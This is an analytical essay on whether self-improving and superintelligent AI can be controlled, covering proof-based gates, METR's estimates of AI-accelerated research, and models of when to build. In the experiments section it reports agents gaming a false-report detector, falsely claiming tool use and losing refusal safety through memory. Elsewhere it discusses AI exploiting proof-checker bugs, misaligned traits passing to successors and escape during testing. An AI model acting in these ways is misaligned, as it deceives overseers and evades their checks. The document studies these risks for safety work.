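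Suppose an AI running a power grid can cut off one district for an hour to avoid a 10% chance of a citywide blackout. Compared with doing nothing, this lowers the risk for most people but harms those in the district. Whether the cutoff counts as harmless depends on how the specification weighs one group against the other, which isn't a mathematical question.

The comparison with doing nothing also becomes less useful as people depend more on the system. After the AI has run the grid for ten years, doing nothing might cause an immediate blackout, and almost any action would look harmless by comparison. The builders could instead compare its actions with what a competent human operator would do, but then they would have to specify what that is.

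### The programme for provable safety

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro nonetheless argue that people should build powerful AI only in forms that provably meet human requirements. They call this the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They expect AI itself to do much of the work, by writing proofs and helping people turn what a neural network has learned into verifiable code.

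*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a general framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or at least a quantified guarantee, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

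In 2024 the British research agency ARIA set out to test a version of this in practice through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme designed by David Dalrymple. The programme originally aimed to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper". Nora Ammann, now its director, writes in the updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that the programme changed course because AI had advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

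The programme had planned to pay a team to train AI for this kind of work. According to an interview published by ARIA (2025), such a team had become less valuable because ordinary AI models would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The programme redirected the £18 million set aside for the training to tools that many AI agents could use to write specifications and proofs together. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also reports £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects, whose aims range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices.

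The programme now concentrates on using AI to verify other systems. That could still help to control self-modification, because an AI could get past a gate by breaking into the computer that runs it, and a verified kernel makes this harder. But the programme no longer depends on persuading developers to put their most capable models behind a gate. Ammann's reasons for the change concern the pace of AI and the politics of agreement, and neither is evidence that the mathematics would fail.

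Part of the mathematical plan relies on certificates, which are hard to find but easy to check. The limit of 10 in the tank example is a simple one. Someone had to find a number that the tank could never exceed, but anyone can confirm it with one line of arithmetic. For a power grid with a neural controller, the certificate might be a neural network trained by an AI. The checker would only have to confirm that this network has the right properties, so people wouldn't need to trust the AI that trained it.

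### Who verifies the verifier?

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that no proof can provide complete certainty. A proof is only as trustworthy as its verifier, which needs its own verifier, and so on indefinitely. In practice, the chain usually ends with a human, whom nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy concludes that AI, especially superintelligence, is unverifiable and therefore potentially unsafe.

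The regress is real, but it limits certainty more than control. Yampolskiy accepts that more checking makes errors less likely and that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". If a checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, and a second makes independent mistakes at the same rate, only one false proof in a million gets past both. The mistakes might not be independent, especially if an AI is looking for a proof that fools both, but that is a reason to use small checkers with different designs rather than to give up on proof.

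Yampolskiy also proposes that the more capable a system is, the less people can predict, verify or control it. In support, he quotes Gerwin Klein, a leader of the seL4 proof, who said that if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, "by definition you cannot verify that it is safe". Klein is right if safety depends on everything the system does. But seL4's security proofs show that people can verify some limits on programs whose behaviour they can't predict at all.

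Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof deals with symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as those symbols describe it correctly. He doubts that anyone will soon have models and measurements of human bodies or societies good enough to prove that an AI's actions won't hurt people. Biologists can't list everything a new molecule will do in a person's body the way engineers can list everything a processor instruction is supposed to do.

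One reply is that a guarantee doesn't always need an exact model. The proof about the tank needs only an upper limit on how much water comes in, not a prediction of the water level, and it works for any pattern of use below that limit. The languages ARIA is developing are meant to handle ranges of possibilities, including cases where nobody can assign a probability. Ammann also wants systems to compare the model with new observations while they run and warn people when the two disagree.

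This answers Dickson for pumps, power grids and computer memory, where engineers know what to measure and can leave a safety margin. It is a weaker answer for a superintelligence that talks to people, does research and builds new machines. A margin wide enough to cover everything such a system might cause would probably forbid most of what makes it useful. A warning might also come too late, after the system had done something irreversible that the model left out.

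### What cheap proofs would change

At the rate of the original seL4 project, one person can design, write and verify about 300 lines of code a year. A program of a million lines would take over 3,000 person-years. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing unverified code. Ammann cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a job that would take human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. At seL4's rate, a verified version would have taken more than 50 person-years.

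AI is now making proofs easier to produce too. In 2026 AI systems solved several long-standing problems in mathematics, and researchers had some of the results checked in Lean, the language that Moser and colleagues used for their theorems about gates. Whether a proof passes the checker doesn't depend on who wrote it or why, so people can use proofs from an AI they don't trust, and in the best case even from a superintelligence.

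Automating proof work could remove one of the strongest practical objections to a gate that requires proofs for self-modification. A company that insists on proofs will fall far behind its rivals if each change to a system takes a person-year of proof work, but the delay hardly matters if an AI can update the proof in an hour. A cautious gate would also reject fewer good changes, because many of those it now has to reject are probably safe, and nobody has had time to find a proof.

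Making proofs easier to find doesn't make the specification or the model more accurate. Ammann expects trust to shift to the specification and the model as AI takes over the search for proofs, and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. If AI agents produce a thousand verified components a day, people may have to review as many specifications. They could ask an AI to write the specifications too, but they would still have to judge whether those specifications match what they want.

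Bugs in the proof checker also matter more when an AI writes the proofs. Developers have found about one critical bug a year in Coq, the proof checker used to verify CompCert, and one of them made it possible to prove a contradiction. Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would exploit such a bug by accident. But an AI rewarded for every accepted proof might find one by trying many approaches, and a superintelligence that wanted to get a bad patch accepted could look for one deliberately.

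An unsafe patch might pass the gate even if the proof checker has no bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a programmer who means to assume that some natural number is less than 10 but types 0 instead. No natural number is less than 0, so the assumption makes the logic inconsistent, and any patch can then be proved safe. A gate should therefore reject any patch that adds assumptions, unless people have approved them.

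### A patch that keeps a memory limit

Suppose an AI's planner may use at most 1,000 megabytes of memory, and the AI proposes a patch that changes how the planner stores possible plans. The patched planner keeps up to 400 plans of at most 2 megabytes each and uses up to 150 megabytes for everything else. When the list is full, it deletes the lowest-scoring plan before adding another.

The proof is short. The list starts empty, and the planner adds a plan only when there are fewer than 400, so there are never more than 400. The most memory it can use is

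400 × 2 + 150 = 950 megabytes

This holds for every task, however long the planner runs. A checker could confirm it almost instantly, and the gate could accept the patch.

The guarantee still depends on the model. The 150 megabytes might leave out the stack, the type of memory that ran out in Verdi. The builders might have used a model like CompCert's, in which a program's requests for memory always succeed. Or the planner might store plans on a rented computer elsewhere, where the limit doesn't apply.

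Even if the model is right, the proof doesn't establish what the system aims to do. Like the earlier planner patch, this one may tend to discard plans that include a request for permission. A malicious version could give those plans low scores on purpose. The same proof would work for both versions because it uses only the number and size of the plans, so the builders can't use it to tell which version they have.

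The builders could also specify that adding a request for permission never lowers a plan's score. The verification competition includes similar properties, which allow a change to the input to move the output in only one direction. If the network that scores the plans were small enough, a tool might be able to prove that it meets this specification. The planner would then never delete a plan because the plan asks for permission. But it could still phrase its requests so that people agree to things they would refuse if they understood them. To rule that out, the builders would need to specify what it means for a person to understand a request.

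## What have self-improving systems shown so far?

No leading AI model yet builds its successor without people, but AI does a fast-growing share of the work. The people who check the results rely mostly on tests and their own judgement, because nobody can yet prove much about what a large neural network will do. Researchers have also built small experimental agents that edit their own code or learn from their own experience, and have measured how this affects the agents' abilities and safety.

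### How much of AI research does AI do?

The change is clearest in programming. Anthropic said in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems, up from a few per cent before early 2025 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). Its engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as a few years earlier.

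Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated what the figure implies for a researcher's total output. In every economic model Kwa used, coding agents alone more than doubled that output. This assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which may be generous, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

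GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), whose many authors include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, gives a broader figure. Anthropic reported that, as of August, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. The share roughly doubled each month, which can't continue because two more doublings would take it past 100%.

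The 26% is Anthropic's own count, and GovAI's summary doesn't explain how the company calculated it. The percentage depends heavily on the unit. Suppose AI completes 26 tasks that would each take a person an hour, while people complete 74 tasks that each take eight hours. AI has then done 26% of the tasks but only about 4% of the work, measured by time. The rise from 1% is probably better evidence than the 26% figure itself, provided that Anthropic counted the same way both times.

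Staff estimates of how much AI helps them are not very reliable either. In a review published in May 2026, METR found that a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the model in question was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, mainly because of other evidence.

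Experiments have their own problems. In early 2025, METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools had made them faster. In an update a year later, METR (2026) thought programmers were probably getting more of a speed-up, but had trouble measuring it. Lower pay had changed which programmers took part, and those who ran several AI agents at once couldn't reliably report how long they spent on each task.

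### METR's estimate of the acceleration

METR tried a more direct approach in autumn 2026, when a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The team reviewed benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and figures on training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

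The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models climbed this scale before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) collects the results:

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on its own index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
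| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The figure for all developers could be lower for at least two reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate, could explain the data from the public models alone. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

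Readers have to rely on METR's judgement for much of the case behind the conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic did so on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers speed up. METR was free to disclose the redaction.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace had doubled, for example, it would have risen by only about 20% without the extra help from AI.

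Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the rate of progress may require much more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. Suppose better methods used to provide 60% of it. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the contribution from methods must rise from 0.6 to 1.6, about 2.7 times its previous level, to double the total from 1 to 2.

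Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra's simple model gives the two inputs equal weight, so with the same computing power, 2.7 times the progress on methods takes 2.7², or about 7 times, the work. Cotra's range is 4 to 9 times, and perhaps 10 by now, because researchers have used up the easier ideas. Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but people have misjudged their own speed before, and the model leaves out a lot.

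Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which gives Good's argument some support. But a year of benchmark scores from one company is little to extrapolate from, and most of the tasks have answers that a computer can grade. Forecasters have also underestimated progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration.

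### Why people still approve the main steps

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive that calls for slower progress, describes recursive self-improvement as starting to happen across the industry. That is true in the looser sense of the term, but fully autonomous self-improvement hasn't happened yet. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that AI can't yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described early signs that it might soon be able to.

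So people are still in charge of those steps largely because AI can't do them alone. This control is weaker than an approval step that a company has decided to keep, because it will disappear as the models improve unless someone replaces it with a rule. Approval can also become less meaningful before it disappears. If AI produces ten times as many changes and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a tenth of the attention.

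Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for accelerated progress. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for accelerated progress. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment of the acceleration that the company had probably crossed it already.

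### An agent that edits its own code

Smaller systems already modify themselves without anyone approving each change. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that accepts changes based on test results alone, without the proof that a Gödel machine requires.

The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and the code around it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores, and gives it records of tasks it failed. The agent proposes and makes a change to its own code, while the language model stays the same. If the new version can still edit code, it attempts a set of programming tasks and joins the archive with its score.

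After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the improvements were practical changes a human engineer might have made, such as adding better tools for viewing and editing files, or trying several solutions and choosing among them.

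Two comparisons indicate that being able to return to an older version contributed more to the gains than letting improved agents make the changes. The best SWE-bench score was 39% when the original agent made all the changes, but only 23% when the system had no archive and always built on its latest version. Some ancestors of the best agent had scored worse than their own parents, so requiring a gain at every step might have prevented the system from producing that agent.

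Keeping the worse versions did no harm here because they were coding agents in a closed test environment. A superintelligence that explored the same way would produce many discarded versions of itself, all of which would have to stay contained.

The agents sometimes reported using a tool, such as one that runs tests, when they had not. In an experiment, the team asked the system to reduce these false reports and scored the agents with an automatic detector. One agent got a perfect score by removing the text that the detector relied on, without fixing the problem. People noticed because the system kept a record of every change.

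A statistical gate would have accepted this change too, because the measured score did improve. The agent only had to be able to alter something the score depended on; it didn't need to be highly capable or understand why people wanted the fault fixed. In the main experiments, the agents could not change the tests or the archive's rules, which is one reason the gains there are more believable.

### Safety lost through experience

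An agent can become less safe without editing its code or gaming a test. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren, Qian and colleagues (2025) looked for unintended harmful side effects in agents that change through their own activity. The changes could affect an agent's weights, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps it follows to handle a task).

In the experiment on memory, a coding agent kept records of earlier tasks and consulted them when it received new ones, while its underlying model stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had any records and 54.4% afterwards. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. A likely reason for the change is that the records contained many cases in which the agent had complied with a request and hardly any in which refusing had been the right response.

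Another agent redesigned its workflow to get better at programming. Its refusal rate started lower, at 46.3%, and fell to 6.3%. Agents that trained on problems they generated themselves also mostly became less safe.

The paper also describes a more ordinary case. A customer-service agent learns from its records that refunds lead to good ratings, so it starts offering them to customers who only asked a question. Pei Wang expected goals to shift in a similar way. Nobody gave the agent the goal of handing out refunds, and its ratings would not reveal the problem.

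These agents had no gate that checked safety, so the results show what can happen when people select for performance alone. A builder could rerun the safety tests after every hundred tasks and delete the memory if the refusal rate fell. Reminding an agent to treat its memories as reference material rather than rules recovered only part of the lost safety.

Undoing changes to an agent's weights may not be as easy as deleting a memory. Wang and colleagues, who argue that a safe system has to remain teachable, point to research showing that neural networks that keep learning for a long time can gradually lose the ability to learn anything new, even when they remain good at what they already do. If this happened to an agent that trained itself, further training might do little to correct a fault that people had found, and the safest remedy would be to restore an older copy.

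### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models increasingly produce training data for later models, so a successor may learn directly from its predecessor. Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data that seem unrelated to it.

Researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls, and then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained another copy of the original model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

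Students also picked up more worrying traits. One teacher had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and its students were trained on its filtered output, such as numbers or worked mathematics problems. In one test, these students gave seriously misaligned answers to almost 10% of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of a normal teacher. Other language models that inspected the data didn't reliably detect the trait.

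The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A toy example with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why a shared starting point matters. Both weights start at 0, and the model's behaviour depends on them as follows:

- liking for owls = a
- number it writes = a + b

Training the teacher to like owls raises *a* to 1, so the teacher writes the number 1. The student starts from the weights the teacher had before this training and is trained only to write that number. Ordinary training adjusts *a* and *b* equally, because they contribute equally to the number, and stops when both are 0.5. The student has acquired half of the teacher's liking for owls without seeing anything about owls. In a differently built model, the liking might be *a* − *b*, and the same training would leave it at 0.

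Cloud and colleagues prove a general version. If a teacher takes one small training step from some starting weights, and a student with the same starting weights takes a small step towards imitating the teacher's output on any data at all, the student doesn't move away from the teacher. Let *v* be the teacher's step and *J* the table of how much each output changes with each weight. With squared error, the student's step is proportional to JᵀJv, and

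v · JᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

so the two steps never point in opposite directions. The theorem covers only small steps, but the experiments with language models suggest that the effect survives much longer training.

Checking the training data is not enough to control self-modification. If an AI system prepares data for a successor that starts from the same weights, a fault could pass to the successor even though every item in the data looks harmless. People would have to test the successor itself or start it from different weights. They would also need to know which model produced the data, which gets harder as more of the world's text comes from AI.

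The result is also relevant to Salib's argument that an AI would fear its successor because it couldn't copy its own goals. Some traits apparently do transfer without anyone having to locate them in the weights. But even a fondness for owls transferred only partly, and an AI that built a successor with a new design would lose most of the effect. Neither an AI that wanted to preserve its goals nor people who wanted to pass on good values could rely on it.

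### Can AI help with the checking?

If AI speeds up research, it might also speed up the work of making AI safe. An experiment at Anthropic suggests that it can when the problem is well defined. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers on small open models. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

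Each of the ten failures came with a score, so the agents could try something, see whether the score improved and try again. METR found that progress was fastest on this kind of task. The Darwin Gödel Machine, on a task of the same kind, removed the evidence of a fault instead of fixing it, so someone has to check that a better score means a better model. People can still check this in small models with known failures.

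Deciding which research is worth doing has no such score. Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) tested this ability in *TASTE*, where a model reads two safety research proposals and has to pick the one experts preferred. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people.

The best model's 60% is about 55 of the 92 pairs. Tossing a coin would get 46 right on average, and between 37 and 55 about 95% of the time, so the model's score was barely distinguishable from luck. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models, and they scored near or below chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). With so few pairs, a score slightly below chance doesn't mean much, but there was no sign that the models had improved on this test as they had at other things.

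Experts disagree often enough that a person matches their labels only about three times in four, and nobody yet knows which of the proposals would have worked. A model could therefore have good judgement and still score poorly on TASTE. But a company that wanted AI to approve changes to other AI systems would need some evidence of good judgement, and TASTE doesn't provide it. Proof checking remains the most trustworthy form of automated checking because it doesn't depend on such judgement, but it also covers the fewest questions about a neural network.

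For now, AI seems better at improving a system on a given measure than at choosing the measure. If that continues, automated research could make capabilities grow faster than people's ability to judge whether the changes are safe. The opposite could also happen if researchers learn to turn more safety questions into measurable ones.

### Why the present risk is low

In October 2026, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers thought the claim was probably right for the models of July 2026, mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause such a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to alignment training, and found the company's report "far from adequate for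 confidently ruling out misalignment".

This was a fairly light review, based only on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. The judgement is reassuring about those models, but the reason behind it will stop applying as models improve. By METR's other estimate, models are improving about twice as fast as they used to.

Current AI systems can already do damage that nobody asked for. In 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on outside targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face.

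### From today's agents to a superintelligence

Failures in today's systems are useful evidence about a superintelligence when their causes don't depend on the system being weak. An agent that selects changes to itself by a score will tend to find ones that raise the score, whether or not they help, and a more capable agent can search more widely. Experience can shift an agent's behaviour at any level of ability if nobody checks for it. Greater capability alone is no reason to expect these problems to go away, although better training might reduce them.

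We can learn much less from the exact rates. The fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4% was measured in one agent with one kind of memory, and a superintelligence is very unlikely to have the same design. It might fully understand what its makers wanted, and then any remaining failures would come from its goals rather than from confusion.

Successes are harder to generalize to a superintelligence. People caught the Darwin Gödel Machine's false success by reading the record of its changes, but they may not be able to follow changes made by a system that understands AI design far better than they do. The archive of earlier versions worked because a bad version couldn't stop anyone from using a good one, which a superintelligent version might be able to do. If an agent behaves well after 80 rounds of self-modification while its language model stays fixed, that doesn't show that its goals would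 survive thousands of changes to the model itself.

None of these experiments directly tests the Löbian obstacle or the argument for goal preservation. Today's models don't have a utility function that anyone can inspect, so an experimenter can compare a successor's behavior with its predecessor's but can't check whether their goals are the same. An agent that never resisted a change to its goals might be safe, or it might not have understood the change.

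Repeated measurements would be more informative than any single result. Researchers could plant known faults in successive generations of self-modifying systems and record how many reviewers find, much as Fonseca and colleagues did with verified code. If the share found fell from 95% to 80% to 60% over three generations, builders would have good reason to stop before the systems became too hard to review. A steady 95% would be encouraging, but only about the kinds of faults people know how to plant.

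## When is it rational to bet on control?

Nobody has proved that people can control a superintelligence or that they can't, and experiments on today's systems don't settle the matter. Anyone able to build one would therefore have to decide whether to do so without knowing whether it could be controlled. A simple model shows how much risk might be worth taking, but the result depends on how much people value success and on a probability that nobody has measured.

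### Now, later or never

Give the present world a value of 1. A superintelligence that stays under control raises this to *B*, and one that escapes control reduces it to 0. If *p* is the chance of failure, building has an expected value (the average of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) of (1 − p)B. Building now is better than never building if

(1 − p)B > 1, which means p < 1 − 1/B

If success would make the world 25% better, *B* is 1.25 and the chance of failure must be below 20%. If success would make the world twice as good, the limit is 50%. These limits apply if every failure would destroy everything people care about. They would be higher if many people would survive a failure, and lower if a failure could be worse than extinction.

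People can usually also wait. Suppose two years of safety research would cut the chance of failure from 20% to 10%, and each year of delay would reduce the value of success by 2%.

- Building now is worth 0.80 × B = 0.80B.
- Building in two years is worth 0.90 × 0.98² × B = 0.864B.

Waiting beats building now whatever *B* is, and would do so as long as it brought the risk below about 16.7%. With *B* at 1.25, building now is worth the same as never building, while waiting is worth 1.08. Because waiting is also an option, showing that building now is better than never building doesn't justify building now, and showing that it is too dangerous doesn't justify a permanent ban.

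Waiting can be the better choice even if it makes the system no safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. Suppose *B* is 1.5 and the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Building now is worth 0.725 × 1.5, or about 1.09. If two years of tests would reveal the true risk, people could wait and build only if it is 5%, which is worth about 1.18 after accounting for the loss from delay. This assumes that the tests can tell the two cases apart and that the builders would accept a bad result.

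How much a month of research improves safety is the hardest number to estimate. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay AI development by no more than a year. In Gan's main scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Staying under the cap requires safety research to reduce the danger of the final model by a factor of 57, or almost six halvings. Even if a company used all its computing power for this research, it would need about 17 of the 30 months available. If research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator could not keep both promises.

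If research is somewhat more productive than that minimum, a company could reduce the risk to 8% by doing safety research before developing its models. Customers would lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Computing power quadruples each year in the scenario, which limits the loss from starting late. A company that starts a year late can follow the original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use much of the rest for safety. The scenario relies on the judgement of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so its percentages only illustrate the trade-off.

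### What wealth and longer lives are worth

The value of *B* depends partly on how much people gain from becoming richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year people use it. For an average American, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. Jones shows that they should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times a year's consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk.

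How soon they reach that point depends on how quickly the benefit of extra wealth shrinks as people get richer, which economists measure by γ (gamma). If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. The value of a year of life is then 6 + log *c*, where *c* is consumption relative to today, and this value reaches 10 when people are 55 times as rich. Getting that rich takes 40 years and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three.

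If γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer, so they should stop after four and a half years, having taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the stopping point drops from 10 to 5. That is below today's value of 6, so they should never start.

Jones also considers a one-time risk that people take when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk at which adopting the AI is better than never doing so.

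| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited wealth at once | Growth of 10% and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. In the simpler model's terms, growth five times as fast as normal gives a *B* of only about 1.05. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years justifies far more risk, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether a superintelligence would make people live much longer or mainly make them richer.

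Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up" and leaves out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, added pauses to the model. After correcting an error in the code, Houlden found that a pause was best under some of the assumptions tested.

### Bostrom's dying patient

Longer lives are central to the argument of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). The paper surprised many readers because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction. It compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it the disease will kill them a little later.

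Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. *B* is then 35, so launching now is better than never launching if the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% is the most quoted figure, but it only compares now with never. Bostrom then lets people wait while research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. The best time to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

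(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* is the rate at which the risk shrinks. The formula and Bostrom's results give these waiting times:

| Cut in the remaining risk each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
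| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

The second row illustrates the tradeoff behind the result. At a risk of 19%, another year of research lowers the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people die during that year, and about four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch. The gain and the loss are about equal at that point, and waiting longer leads to more deaths than it prevents.

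People who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because most of the extra 1,400 years lie far ahead. If they value each year 3% less than the one before, the wait in the second row rises from 8 months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20%. If research makes no progress and the risk is 50%, valuing later years less changes the recommendation from launching at once to never launching.

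In a more detailed version of the model, research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best strategy is then often to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This strategy depends on the system staying contained during the pause. If a superintelligence could escape or alter itself during testing, much of the danger would come before wide deployment, and the time to slow down would be earlier.

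People would also lose less by waiting if medicine could slow ageing without a superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of people becoming confident that age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Launching in 50 years might then make sense, since most people alive now could expect to live to see it.

### Do future generations count?

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who are alive today. If the survival of humanity matters too, delay is much less harmful, because the deaths that occur during it are a terrible loss but don't end humanity. The main risk of delay is then that something else wipes everyone out in the meantime.

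*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) analyses this version of the choice. Waiting is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than other dangers reduce the chance of surviving that long. If those other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and research removes 10% of the remaining AI risk each year, people should launch when the AI risk is about 0.9%, not 19%. From a starting risk of 20%, they would wait 29 years instead of 8 months.

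Binder was nevertheless surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take. That happens when other dangers are large or research is slow. For instance, with a 1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, the launch point in the same example rises to nearly 9%.

Many of Bostrom's critics think that leaving out future generations makes *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* useless as a guide. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom ignores both people who don't exist yet and most of what living people want. Someone who wants humanity to continue may not accept a high risk of ending it in exchange for a thousand years of good health. A reader of the paper's online version pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. If one of them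 had done so and lost, nobody would be alive now.

Bostrom replied that this view is one part of a more complex one, worth working out separately, and not what he would endorse all things considered. He also thinks governments act more as if they wanted to benefit their present citizens than as if they gave equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Another reader cited falling birth rates as evidence that most people care mainly about the living. The critic accepted that people care less about future generations, but denied that they would be indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive had a happy life. The critic seems right, and even a modest concern for humanity's survival would favour waiting longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

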